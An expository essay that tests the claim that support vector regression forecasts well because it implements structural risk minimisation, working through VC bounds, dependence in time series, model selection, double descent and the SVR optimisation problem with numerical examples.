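# Structural risk minimisation as the justification for support vector regression in time series forecasting

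## The claim and the terms it uses

Support vector regression (SVR) predicts a number from a set of inputs. It fits a function to past examples, ignoring errors smaller than a tolerance ε that the user sets and penalising functions whose output changes steeply with their inputs. Forecasters use it on share prices, oil prices, wind speed and many other time series. Their papers often justify the choice by saying that SVR follows structural risk minimisation (SRM), a principle that the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis set out in the 1970s.

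Cao and Tay (2003), in *Support Vector Machine with Adaptive Parameters in Financial Time Series Forecasting*, give this reason in its standard form. Support vector machines (SVMs), the family to which SVR belongs, are based on structural risk minimisation, which minimises an upper bound on the generalisation error, whereas empirical risk minimisation minimises only the error on the training data. Generalisation error is the expected error on new observations, and an upper bound is a value that this error will not exceed, with some stated probability. If the claim holds, a forecaster who chooses SVR has a mathematical reason to expect small errors before making any forecasts.

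Later papers repeat this wording. In 2019, *Financial time series forecasting using twin support vector regression*, by Gupta, Pratama and colleagues, drew the same contrast between neural networks, which minimise the empirical risk, and the SVM, which follows a principle that "minimizes the upper bound on the generalization error". *Tuning Deep Learning for Predicting Aluminum Prices Under Different Sampling*, from 2026, shortens this to SVR "minimizes structural risk". The wording also appears outside forecasting. *Improved predictive formulae for wave overtopping at sloped breakwaters*, which addresses a coastal engineering problem with no time series, repeats the sentence about upper bounds almost in full and adds that this makes SVR superior at avoiding both overfitting and underfitting.

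The papers use similar terms but differ in how much they claim. Basak, Pal and Patranabis (2007), in *Support Vector Regression*, wrote that the method "attempts to minimize" the bound. Jain (2012), in *Modeling river stage–discharge–sediment rating relation using support vector regression*, was more careful still and called SVMs "an approximate implementation" of SRM. *An Enhanced Prediction Model for Energy Consumption in Residential Houses* (2025) states that the principle "ensures strong generalization performance". Ensuring good forecasts is a much stronger claim than approximating a principle that aims at a low bound, and most of the argument concerns the difference between these claims.

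The contrast with neural networks is also weaker than it sounds. In *A tutorial on support vector regression*, the standard introduction to the method, Smola and Schölkopf (2004) write the SVR objective as training error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, and note that neural networks trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, minimise a similar expression. The claim therefore needs a particular link between SVR's penalty and a bound, since having a penalty does not by itself distinguish SVR from neural networks.

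### Where the principle and the method came from

Smola and Schölkopf trace SVR to the Generalized Portrait algorithm, which Vapnik worked on with Lerner and with Chervonenkis in 1963 and 1964. SRM came a decade later, in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's *Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1974), a book in Russian about classification, the sorting of objects into categories. Vapnik's books of 1982 and 1995 extended the theory to estimating numerical functions, and the 1995 book, *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, contains the formulation of SVR that forecasters still use.

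By then Vapnik was at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where a group developed the modern support vector machine from 1992 onwards. It was first applied to recognising printed and handwritten characters, and good results on regression and time series followed in 1997. The order matters a little because scanned characters from many writers are fairly close to the kind of data the theory assumes, whereas a series of daily prices is not, partly because of how forecasters prepare it.

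### Turning a series into regression pairs

A regression method learns from pairs, each made up of an input x and a target y. A time series is a single sequence of numbers, so the forecaster must first turn it into pairs. The input is usually a lag vector, which contains d consecutive values of the series, and the target is the next value. With d = 2, the series 3, 5, 4, 6, 8, 7 gives a first pair with input (3, 5) and target 4. Moving one step along the series gives a second pair with input (5, 4) and target 6. The six numbers give four pairs in total, and a series of N numbers gives N − d pairs.

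| Pair | Lag vector (x₁, x₂) | Target y | Forecast A: x₂ | Forecast B: 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | (4, 6) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | (6, 8) | 7 | 8 | 16 |

Real applications differ mainly in scale. Gupta and colleagues predicted each closing price from the previous five, so d = 5. A typical share in their collection has 751 prices from 2015 to 2017, which yield 746 pairs. In *Enhancing Crude Oil Price Forecasting through Hybrid VMD–SVR Models*, Maaboudi, Fotros and Babaali (2026) fed their direct forecasting models lagged oil prices and lagged moving averages.

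### Loss, risk and overfitting

A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each error. Forecast A in the table repeats the last value, and its errors on the four pairs have sizes 1, 2, 2 and 1. The average loss is 1.5 under absolute loss and 2.5 under squared loss. SVR's loss is zero for errors of size up to ε and equals the excess over ε for larger ones, so with ε = 1 the four losses are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5.

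Such an average over the n training pairs is the empirical risk, or training error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

The quantity that a forecaster cares about is the risk, the expected loss on a new observation:

R(f) = E[ℓ(y, f(x))].

The expectation is taken over the distribution that produces the pairs. That distribution is unknown, so R(f) cannot be computed, and R̂(f) is used in its place. Applied papers call R(f) the "generalisation error".

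Empirical risk minimisation fixes a class of functions and picks the one with the lowest training error. That function can still predict new data badly, as forecast B shows. Suppose that only the first three pairs are available for training, and that the class consists of all functions of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The three adjustable numbers allow an exact fit to the three pairs, and forecast B, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 12, is the only function in the class with zero training error. On the fourth pair it predicts 16 where the series has 7, an error of 9. The crude forecast A, whose average absolute error on the training pairs was 1.67, misses by 1.

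This is overfitting, a low training error that comes from the flexibility of the class and carries no information about new data. Vapnik's theory addresses it by taking account of capacity, which is how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. The best known of several measures of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) describes SRM as minimising the sum of the empirical error and an additional term, which one can read as a penalty for the complexity of the class. SVR penalises the squared norm of the weights, w₁² + w₂² in this example, so a flatter function receives a smaller penalty. The squared norm is 8 for forecast B, 1 for forecast A and 0 for a constant forecast.

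### Independence, autocorrelation and stationarity

Training error reliably estimates risk only if the training pairs are representative of future pairs. The classical theory therefore assumes that the pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every pair comes from the same distribution and knowing one gives no information about any other. With independence, the average of n losses converges to its expected value at a known rate as n grows. Ten copies of one observation, by contrast, add ten terms to the average but no more information than a single copy. Smola and Schölkopf introduce the i.i.d. assumption when they define risk, but their first example of training data, two sections earlier, is a currency's exchange rate on subsequent days.

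Building pairs from lag vectors makes them dependent, because neighbouring pairs share values. In the table, the number 4 is the target of pair 1, the second input of pair 2 and the first input of pair 3. Anyone who has seen pair 1 already knows two of the three numbers in pair 2, and this would be true even if the six numbers were throws of a die. With d lags, each pair holds d + 1 values and shares d of them with the next pair. In the share price data of Gupta and colleagues, neighbouring pairs have five of their six values in common.

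That overlap matters when the data are split for testing. Gupta and colleagues divided their data into ten parts at random and tested a function on each part after training it on the other nine. Under such a split, about 99 per cent of test pairs have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, which also holds prices from after the date to be predicted. The resulting score measures how well SVR fills gaps in a known history, which is easier than forecasting. Maaboudi and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the earlier portion of their oil prices and testing on the later portion.

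A forecaster can remove the overlap by discarding most of the pairs and keeping windows with no values in common. If the values are independent, these windows are too, so 751 independent numbers would yield 125 independent windows of six. But in most real series the values are related. Autocorrelation is the correlation between values k steps apart in a series; for the six numbers above, the usual estimate at k = 1 is about 0.36. It captures only linear relations, so a series can have no autocorrelation and still be dependent, as when calm days follow calm days and volatile days follow volatile ones while the direction of each move stays unpredictable.

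A series can be forecast from its own past only if its values depend on one another, so better data would not remove this violation of the independence assumption. If the values were independent, the lag vector would contain no information about the next value, and no function of it could predict that value better than a constant.

The other half of i.i.d., identical distribution, holds for the pairs if the series is stationary, meaning that its joint distributions do not change when it is shifted in time. Any six consecutive values, for example, have the same joint distribution in March as in October. A stationary series can still be autocorrelated. If each value equals 0.8 times the previous one plus fresh random noise, the series is strongly autocorrelated, and it is stationary once it has settled down. Changing 0.8 to 1 gives a random walk, which is not stationary because its spread grows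 without limit. R(f) keeps its meaning in a stationary series even though the pairs are dependent. Without stationarity, R(f) is ambiguous because the expected loss on a new observation depends on when the observation arrives.

Financial and energy series are often non-stationary, and forecasters know this. Gupta and colleagues call non-stationarity one of the two key difficulties of financial prediction, in the same article that credits the SVM with minimising a bound. Maaboudi and colleagues describe oil prices as non-stationary and subject to structural breaks, meaning dates at which the behaviour of the series changes. In their sample, which starts at the end of 2008, the price once fell by 42.36 per cent in a day.

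### The six premises

The standard claim bases an expectation about future forecasts on a fact about an algorithm, in a single sentence. This inference requires the following premises, which few applied papers state separately.

1. Low training error together with low capacity guarantees low risk. This is a matter for mathematics: there must be a theorem that limits R(f) by R̂(f) plus a term that grows with capacity.

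2. SVR chooses its function by minimising such a guarantee. The theorem might be true and SVR might still minimise something else, for instance a sum that resembles the bound but weighs the two parts differently. Jain's "approximate implementation" concedes some of this ground.

3. Having few support vectors is further evidence of good generalisation. Support vectors are the training points that carry a non-zero coefficient in the fitted function; SVR can drop all the others without changing its forecasts. *Resilient frequency stabilization of renewable-penetrated microgrids via deep learning and machine learning*, which applies SVR to wind speed, mentions this sparse prediction function just before it names SRM as the method's advantage. Smola and Schölkopf note that the complexity of the function's representation depends, in a sense, only on the number of support vectors. Whether a short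 representation also means a low risk is a separate matter.

4. The guarantee survives dependence between observations. The classical proofs assume independent pairs, and lag vectors from an autocorrelated series are dependent twice over, through the overlap of the windows and through the series itself.

5. The bound is tight enough to guide choices. A true statement that the average error will stay below some enormous figure gives no reason to prefer one function to another, or SVR to a neural network.

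6. The future follows the same distribution as the past. A bound on risk concerns new observations from the distribution that produced the training data. If the oil market has changed in the meantime, the guarantee may be perfectly valid for a market that no longer exists.

The third premise is an extra argument that the claim does not need. The guarantee depends on all of the other five, so it is lost if any one of them fails. SVR may still forecast a given series well for reasons unrelated to a bound, but the evidence for it then has to come from its forecasts rather than from Vapnik's theorem.

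## Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the kind of theorem that premise 1 requires for classification problems, such as predicting whether a time series will rise or fall at the next step. Here the input is a lag vector, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of a rule is therefore its probability of being wrong, which is 0.5 for a coin toss. The theorem assumes that the pairs of lag vector and outcome are independent, which we also assume for now.

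### One rule and many rules

For a single rule that the forecaster wrote down before looking at the data, elementary statistics is enough. The training error is an average of n independent losses, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, gives

P(|R(f) − R̂(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With n = 1,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when ε is about 0.043, so the training error of such a rule lies within about 0.043 of its risk with probability at least 95 per cent.

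Training, however, picks a rule because its training error is low, and the inequality does not cover a rule picked for that reason. If 1,000 rules predict no better than coin tosses, each has a risk of 0.5, yet over 1,000 observations the best of them will typically have a training error of about 0.45. Over ten observations, at least one of them will more likely than not make no mistakes.

The way out is to require that training error be close to risk for every function in the class at once. Whichever function the training then selects, the guarantee covers it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this the "wysiwyg" property, from "what you see is what you get". The requirement may look excessive, since the forecaster will use only one function. But Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, presents it as unavoidable: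 the risk of the function with the lowest training error converges to the lowest risk in the class if, and only if, the worst gap in the class shrinks to zero. (The gap that matters is the one in the dangerous direction, where training error understates risk.)

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a class of N functions, the chance that any function deviates by more than ε is therefore at most 2N exp(−2nε²). The margin grows slowly with N. At n = 1,000 and 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.043 for one function, 0.073 for a thousand and 0.094 for a million.

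### Counting the rules that differ on the data

Most useful classes contain infinitely many rules. A linear rule, for example, predicts a rise when w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b is positive, and the weights can take any values. On a finite set of lag vectors, however, many choices of weights produce the same predictions. The growth function G(n) is the largest number of distinct patterns of predictions that the class can produce on n points.

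If each of n points can take one of two labels, there are 2ⁿ possible labellings. A class of rules shatters the points if it can produce every labelling, and its VC dimension h is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, straight lines in a plane can separate any three points that are not on one line in all eight ways, but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Burges (1998) proves in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* that linear rules with d inputs have h = d + 1.

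The useful fact is what happens beyond h. Up to n = h, the growth function is 2ⁿ. After that it can grow only as a power of n, and McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2016), in *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting*, state the limit as

G(n) ≤ (en/h)ʰ.

For h = 10 and n = 1,000, this gives about 10²⁴ patterns, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible patterns. The union bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of patterns. A class of infinite VC dimension can produce all 2ⁿ patterns at every n, so this logarithm grows in proportion to n.

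The number of parameters is not a substitute for VC dimension. Burges reports an example by Levin and Denker of a classifier that has one parameter, α, and labels x by the sign of sin(αx). With a suitably large α, it can produce any labelling of any finite number of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so its VC dimension is infinite. The same classifier cannot produce every labelling of four equally spaced points. This does not lower its VC dimension, which depends only on whether some set of each size can be shattered and is therefore a worst-case measure.

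### The bound

One difficulty remains before the count can replace N in the union bound. Two rules that agree on every training point may disagree elsewhere and so have different risks. The proof gets round this with a second, imaginary sample of n pairs. If some rule's training error is far from its risk, it is probably also far from that rule's error on the second sample. The comparison now involves only 2n points, on which the class has at most G(2n) patterns, and the union bound applies to those. For losses with a fixed maximum, McDonald and colleagues give the result as

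P(largest gap |R(f) − R̂(f)| in the class > ε) ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/Υ),

where Υ depends only on the maximum loss. Take Υ = 1 for losses between 0 and 1, replace G(2n) by its limit (2en/h)ʰ, set the right-hand side equal to η and solve for ε. The outcome is the classical bound. With probability at least 1 − η, for every function in the class,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/η))/n].

The square root is the capacity term. It rises with h, falls with n, and does not depend on the distribution that produced the data. A forecaster who knows h can therefore compute the right-hand side without knowing anything about the market or the weather behind the series. Premise 1 was proved half a century ago for independent pairs and bounded losses.

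SVR predicts numbers, so the definitions need extending. The pseudo-dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points for which some choice of thresholds, one per point, lets the class produce every pattern of passing above or below them. Straight lines wx + b can produce every pattern for two values of x, but not for three. If the middle threshold lies on or above the line joining the outer two, no straight line can pass above it and below the others. If it lies below that line, no straight line can pass below it and above the others. The pseudo-dimension is therefore 2, and for linear functions of d lags it is d + 1, as before.

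The restriction to bounded losses is harder to remove. Vapnik notes that for unbounded losses no inequality of this type holds without further information about the functions or the distribution. Absolute error, squared error and SVR's own loss are all unbounded. This matters for oil prices because the error on a single day, such as the crash in Maaboudi and colleagues' sample, can outweigh months of ordinary errors, and a training sample may contain no such day. A forecaster who wants such a bound has to cap the loss or assume something about how rare extreme errors are.

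### Choosing among classes

Within one class, the capacity term is the same for every function, so empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function with the lowest training error, also minimises the bound. The bound can lead to a different choice only when there are several classes, and structural risk minimisation is the method for making that choice. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), Vapnik describes it as minimising training error within each class and then choosing between the resulting functions. The procedure has four steps.

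1. Before seeing the data, fix a sequence of nested classes F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ F₃ …, with rising VC dimensions.
2. In each class, find the function with the lowest training error.
3. Add the capacity term of that class.
4. Choose the function with the smallest sum.

The first step, arranging the classes before training, is easy to neglect. A forecaster who arranged them after training could put the best-fitting function in a class by itself and claim a very small capacity term for it. The bound must also hold for all the classes simultaneously, which Sterkenburg and colleagues ensure by dividing the permitted failure probability η among the classes.

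Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 pairs and considers linear rules that use the last 1, 9 or 49 values of a series. These classes are nested, because setting the extra weights to zero gives the smaller class. Their VC dimensions are 2, 10 and 50. With η = 0.05 and the training errors shown, the calculation is as follows.

| Lags | h | Training error | Capacity term | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
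| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Empirical risk minimisation over the largest class would select the rule with 49 lags, which has an error of 0.05, while SRM selects the rule with nine lags. Dividing η by three raises each bound by less than 0.004 and leaves the choice unchanged.

Even the lowest bound is loose. The chosen rule was wrong on 12 per cent of past calls, but the bound on its future error rate is 38 per cent. The bound for 49 lags is worse than the 50 per cent error rate of a coin toss. At this sample size, any class with h above 53 has a bound above 50 per cent, even if it makes no errors on the training data.

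The choice depends on the amount of training data. If the training errors stayed the same with 100,000 pairs, the bounds would be about 0.32, 0.15 and 0.12, and SRM would pick 49 lags. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991), in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, define the method as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data available.

The procedure does not depend on support vectors. Vapnik's 1991 paper gives three examples of nested classes, all for neural networks, which can be ordered by the number of hidden units, by the size of their weights (which weight decay controls) or by how much their inputs are smoothed. The paper tests a five-layer network on handwritten and printed digits from the US post, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. Ordinary training gave 5.1 per cent errors. A special form of weight decay reduced this to 4.1 per cent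 and smoothing to 3.95 per cent, while a further method, which fitted the predictor locally, reached 3.3 per cent. Vapnik thus demonstrated SRM on neural networks, the method that forecasting papers contrast with it. He judged success by errors on the test data and did not report a value for the bound.

### What the choice guarantees

Besides a limit on the risk of the chosen function, SRM comes with a promise about how that risk compares with the alternatives. Write εₖ for the capacity term of class Fₖ and f̂ for the function that SRM selects, from class F_s. If all training errors are within their capacity terms of the risks, then for any other function f in any class Fₖ,

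R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε_s ≤ R̂(f) + εₖ ≤ R(f) + 2εₖ.

The middle step holds because SRM minimises the sum. Since f and k were arbitrary, the risk of f̂ is at most the minimum, over all classes, of the best risk in the class plus twice the class's capacity term. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality, after an imaginary adviser who knows the true risks. SRM does nearly as well as a forecaster told by the oracle which class to use, and the gap shrinks as n grows.

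In the example, the guarantee is weak because twice the capacity term of the middle class is 0.52, which is already more than the risk of a coin toss. Since the comparison function does not depend on the data, Hoeffding's inequality can be applied to it, which reduces 0.52 to about 0.30. If the best rule with nine lags had a risk of 0.15, the rule chosen by SRM would then have a risk of at most about 0.45.

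The inequality also does not guarantee that any of the classes contains a good function. If the next move of a share price does not depend on its past 49 values, every rule in the table has a risk of about 0.5, and SRM will find one that is nearly as good as the best of them. Choosing classes that contain a good forecaster still requires knowledge of the subject.

### AIC, BIC and a dispute about regression

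Trading fit against complexity is not peculiar to Vapnik's theory. Forecasters commonly choose the number of lags with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For squared error with noise variance σ² and k fitted parameters, the two amount to minimising

AIC: R̂ + 2kσ²/n    BIC: R̂ + k ln(n) σ²/n.

With k = 10 and n = 1,000, AIC adds 0.02σ² to the training error and BIC adds 0.07σ². The capacity term for h = 10 was 0.26, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1. The penalties differ so much because they have different purposes. AIC estimates the expected error on new data, and does so well in large samples when the candidate models are roughly right. BIC is meant to select the true model, and if that model is among the candidates, the probability of selecting it approaches 1 as the sample grows. The VC bound needs a larger penalty because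 it has to hold at every sample size and for the least favourable distribution. McDonald and colleagues see the freedom from large-sample approximations and strong assumptions as the main advantage of such bounds over AIC.

A penalty designed for the worst case may be too heavy for the typical one, and whether SRM selects good regression models in practice became the subject of a public quarrel. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001), Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman compared the three methods over two pages and concluded that SRM performed poorly. Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, objected that the textbook had misapplied the method. For regression they used a modified formula, which divides the training error by

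1 − √(p − p ln p + ln(n)/(2n)), with p = h/n.

For h = 10 and n = 1,000, this raises the training error by about 32 per cent, compared with roughly 2 per cent for AIC and 7 per cent for BIC. Using this version, they found that SRM predicted better than AIC on all their data sets and about as well as BIC.

In *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2003) replied that they had made an honest attempt at a comparison, but conceded that they had apparently not applied SRM in the best way. They also conceded that their original simulation contained careless errors, some of which Cherkassky and Ma had found in the source code Hastie et al. supplied. Later printings replaced "SRM performs poorly overall" with "the performance of SRM is mixed".

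Neither side's results support the claim that SRM is superior in principle. In the more favourable account, it ties with BIC, which is easy to compute. The formula that did well also departs from the theorem, because its constants come from practical experience and no longer guarantee that the result is an upper bound. Later work has tried to improve the formula's other input, the value of h. *Model Selection via the VC Dimension* (2018) estimates h from the data and reports good performance compared with seven other selection techniques.

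### Large classes that fit exactly and still predict well

The capacity term suggests that test error should follow a U-shaped curve as the class grows, falling while larger classes capture more of the pattern and rising once they begin to fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues showed that the curve often continues past the U, a pattern called double descent. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, test error rises up to the interpolation threshold, where the class is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. The related term "benign overfitting" describes a function that fits its training data perfectly, noise included, and still predicts well.

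In 2017, Zhang and colleagues made it hard to argue that the training procedure reaches only a small part of a huge class and therefore uses little capacity. They replaced the labels of a standard set of images with random ones, and common neural networks still learned them almost perfectly. A procedure that can fit arbitrary labels does not have low capacity in the sense of the theorem. Yet the same networks predicted the true labels well, with only slightly more errors when trained without weight decay and other common forms of regularisation.

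The phenomenon also occurs outside neural networks. Belkin and colleagues found it in kernel machines, the family that includes SVR, and statisticians have since proved that it occurs in linear regression. How far it extends is still unclear, even for simple models. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) observes that earlier proofs for linear classification cover rather specialised settings, and that benign overfitting is least well understood when signals are strong, which is where one would expect it to occur most easily.

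*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) overstates the problem when it describes all this as "a breakdown of traditional theory" for very large models. By the theorem, low training error and low capacity together imply low risk, but it does not follow that high capacity implies high risk. Burges warned against that conclusion in 1998, citing the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar past example. The rule has infinite VC dimension and zero training error, yet it often works well. Sterkenburg and colleagues also conclude that the mathematics stands, although in these cases its conditions do not hold and it explains nothing. Applied papers implicitly infer that a method which does not follow SRM should be expected to forecast worse, and this inference fails.

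Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that the classical theory fully explains the second descent if one uses the right bound and the right h. They use a sharper bound that Vapnik also proved, whose capacity term at zero training error is proportional to h/n instead of its square root. At h/n = 0.1, this gives an excess error of about 10 per cent instead of about 32. They limit h to at most one plus the smaller of the number of features and the squared norm of the weights. Past the interpolation threshold, adding features allows an exact fit with smaller weights, so h falls as the network grows. On this account, the second descent is SRM with the functions ordered by norm instead of by size.

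Lee and Cherkassky tested this on images of the digits 5 and 8, with 800 for training and 2,000 for testing, by fitting linear classifiers to a growing number of random features. Test error descended twice, and the calculated curve followed its shape more closely than its level. With 2,000 features, the squared norm was 3.3 and the test error was 3.7 per cent, while their formula gives about 8 per cent. It would give about 14 per cent with the constants that Vapnik proved, which they replaced with smaller ones that suited real data sets. They report that even smaller constants work for clean data but give estimates below the actual error when labels are noisy, so the formula does not guarantee an upper bound on the error. For networks that learn their features, using the norm as h is a hypothesis, which they restrict to wide networks and well-separated classes.

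Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that old theory suffices but gives up the VC dimension. He reproduces benign overfitting with a polynomial of order 150 and a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial describes structured data with a sensible curve, and it can also fit pure noise exactly. VC dimension registers only the second ability. Wilson relies instead on a bound for countable classes, which for losses between 0 and 1 reads

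R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/η))/(2n)].

Here P(f) is a weight assigned to each function before seeing the data, and the weights sum to at most 1. A function with weight 2⁻²⁰, which can be described in 20 bits, has a penalty of 0.09 at n = 1,000 and η = 0.05, regardless of the size of the class. Bounds of this kind have limited the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent, on a ten-category task where guessing gives an error of 90 per cent. The approach is mathematically close to SRM. If one treats every function as its own class and divides η among the functions in proportion to their weights, the formula follows directly from Hoeffding's inequality. The principle of penalising by a capacity fixed in advance therefore works better for very large classes than the VC dimension does.

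Sterkenburg and colleagues are unconvinced by explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual functions. Recent accounts, including *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), attribute good generalisation to implicit regularisation, a preference built into the training, and many describe this as a preference for simple functions. But the length of a function's description depends on the code used, and a small class of complicated functions has the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. Wilson's bound is open to the same objection. It holds for any weights, so it gives a better guarantee for whichever functions the user favoured in advance, and only a few functions can have large weights. The functions that fit real data are also short in a convenient code, but this is a fact about the data and does not follow from the theorem.

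How much of this matters for forecasting depends on noise. If even the best possible rule is wrong with probability q, a rule that fits the training data exactly has zero training error but a risk of at least q, so the gap between the two is at least q however much data there is. For the direction of daily share prices, q is probably not far below 0.5, and the training error of such a rule would be almost no guide to the accuracy of its forecasts. When Lee and Cherkassky added noise to their experiments by corrupting some of the digit labels, the large classes that fitted all the training data predicted worse than the best of the smaller classes. They expect the second descent to give better predictions only where the lowest attainable error is small, say under 5 per cent. The old advice to limit capacity is therefore safest for noisy series, which are the ones for which forecasters most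 often invoke it.

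## Support vector regression and why only some training points count

Many other methods use the same norm penalty as SVR. Whether that penalty makes SVR minimise a bound on future error is a separate question from how the method works. SVR's loss function is more unusual, and it is the reason only some training points determine the fitted function.

### The loss and the optimisation problem

For an error r = y − f(x), the ε-insensitive loss is

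|r|_ε = max(0, |r| − ε).

The loss is therefore zero for errors inside the ε-tube, the band of half-width ε around the function. Wahba, in *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"*, mentions a precursor from around 1969, when satellite data came only in coarse steps. Its loss was zero for errors up to ε and infinite for larger ones. Ignoring small errors makes sense for rounded data, because if readings are rounded to the nearest whole number, an error below 0.5 may be due to rounding alone.

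The simplest version of SVR is equally strict. Among the linear functions f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b that pass within ε of every target, it takes the one with the smallest ½‖w‖², where ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Often no such function exists. Vapnik's formulation therefore permits larger errors and measures the excess with slack variables, ξᵢ for a target above the tube and ξᵢ* for one below it:

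minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ (ξᵢ + ξᵢ*)

subject to yᵢ − f(xᵢ) ≤ ε + ξᵢ,  f(xᵢ) − yᵢ ≤ ε + ξᵢ*,  ξᵢ, ξᵢ* ≥ 0.

This is the primal problem. At its solution, the slack variables add up to the total ε-insensitive loss on the training data. A larger C reduces this loss by giving up more flatness, which produces a closer fit. Smola and Schölkopf point out that because the problem is convex, SVR does not get stuck in local minima as neural networks can.

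Papers scale C differently. *New Support Vector Algorithms* (Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues, 2000) multiplies C by the average slack instead of the sum, so a value copied from one paper into a program that uses a different scaling can be wrong by a factor of n, the number of training points.

### The dual problem and the optimality conditions

Software usually solves an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one unknown per training point instead of one per weight. To derive it, one attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, a number that measures how much the constraint costs at the solution. Let αᵢ belong to the constraint on targets above the tube and αᵢ* to the one on targets below. Setting the derivatives with respect to w, b and the slack variables to zero gives

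w = Σ (αᵢ − αᵢ*) xᵢ,  Σ (αᵢ − αᵢ*) = 0,  0 ≤ αᵢ, αᵢ* ≤ C.

No target can be above and below the tube at once, so at most one multiplier of each pair differs from zero. With βᵢ = αᵢ − αᵢ*, the dual problem is to

maximise Σ yᵢβᵢ − ε Σ |βᵢ| − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢβⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩

subject to −C ≤ βᵢ ≤ C and Σ βᵢ = 0.

The last condition comes from the constant b and disappears if the function has none. The fitted function is

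f(x) = Σ βᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ + b,

and a training point with βᵢ = 0 contributes nothing to it. The remaining points are the support vectors.

Which points these are follows from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. They require the product of each multiplier and the gap left in its constraint to be zero:

αᵢ (ε + ξᵢ − yᵢ + f(xᵢ)) = 0,  (C − αᵢ) ξᵢ = 0,

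with a matching pair for αᵢ*. If a point lies strictly inside the tube, the bracket in the first condition is positive, so αᵢ must be zero, and the same goes for αᵢ*. If the target lies above the tube, ξᵢ is positive and the second condition forces αᵢ = C. On the edge, both conditions hold for any αᵢ from 0 to C, and the rest of the problem settles the value.

| Position of the training point | Coefficient βᵢ |
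|---|---|
| Strictly inside the tube | 0 |
| On the edge | between 0 and C in size |
| Outside the tube | exactly C in size |

The coefficient is positive for targets above the function and negative for targets below it. Each coefficient equals C times the slope of the loss at that point's error. The slope is 0 inside the tube and ±1 outside, and it can take any value in between at the corners.

### A fit to three points

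For example, SVR can fit f(x) = wx, without a constant, to the training points (1, 1.0), (2, 2.2) and (3, 2.6) with ε = 0.5. Every w between 0.85 and about 1.03 keeps all three points in the tube. With C = 1, SVR picks the flattest of these functions, w = 0.85. The errors are 0.15, 0.5 and 0.05, so only the second point is on the edge. The others are strictly inside and have zero coefficients. Since w = Σ βᵢxᵢ, the second point's coefficient must be 0.85/2 = 0.425. The primal and dual objectives both equal 0.361, which confirms that the solution is optimal.

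With C = 0.2, errors are penalised less. Lowering w slightly from 0.85 pushes the second point out of the tube, which adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the objective per unit of w, while the norm term falls by about 0.85 per unit. Lowering w keeps reducing the objective until w = 0.7, where the third point reaches the edge of the tube. Any further reduction would add 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 per unit and remove only 0.7. The second point is now outside the tube with coefficient C = 0.2, and the third point contributes the rest of w with coefficient 0.1.

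| C | w | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.425 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In this example a flatter function has more support vectors, because flattening it leaves more points outside the tube.

With C = 1, deleting the first and third points and training on the second alone still gives w = 0.85. Deleting only the second point changes w to 0.7. *Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* (Evgeniou, Pontil and Poggio, 2000) states the general rule that training again on the support vectors alone reproduces the solution. (In versions that average the loss, C must be rescaled because there are fewer points.) A forecaster cannot use the rule to decide which data to leave out from the start, since the support vectors are known only once the problem is solved. Some algorithms for large data sets apply the rule step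 by step. They train on a portion of the data, keep its support vectors, add points that fall outside the current tube and train again.

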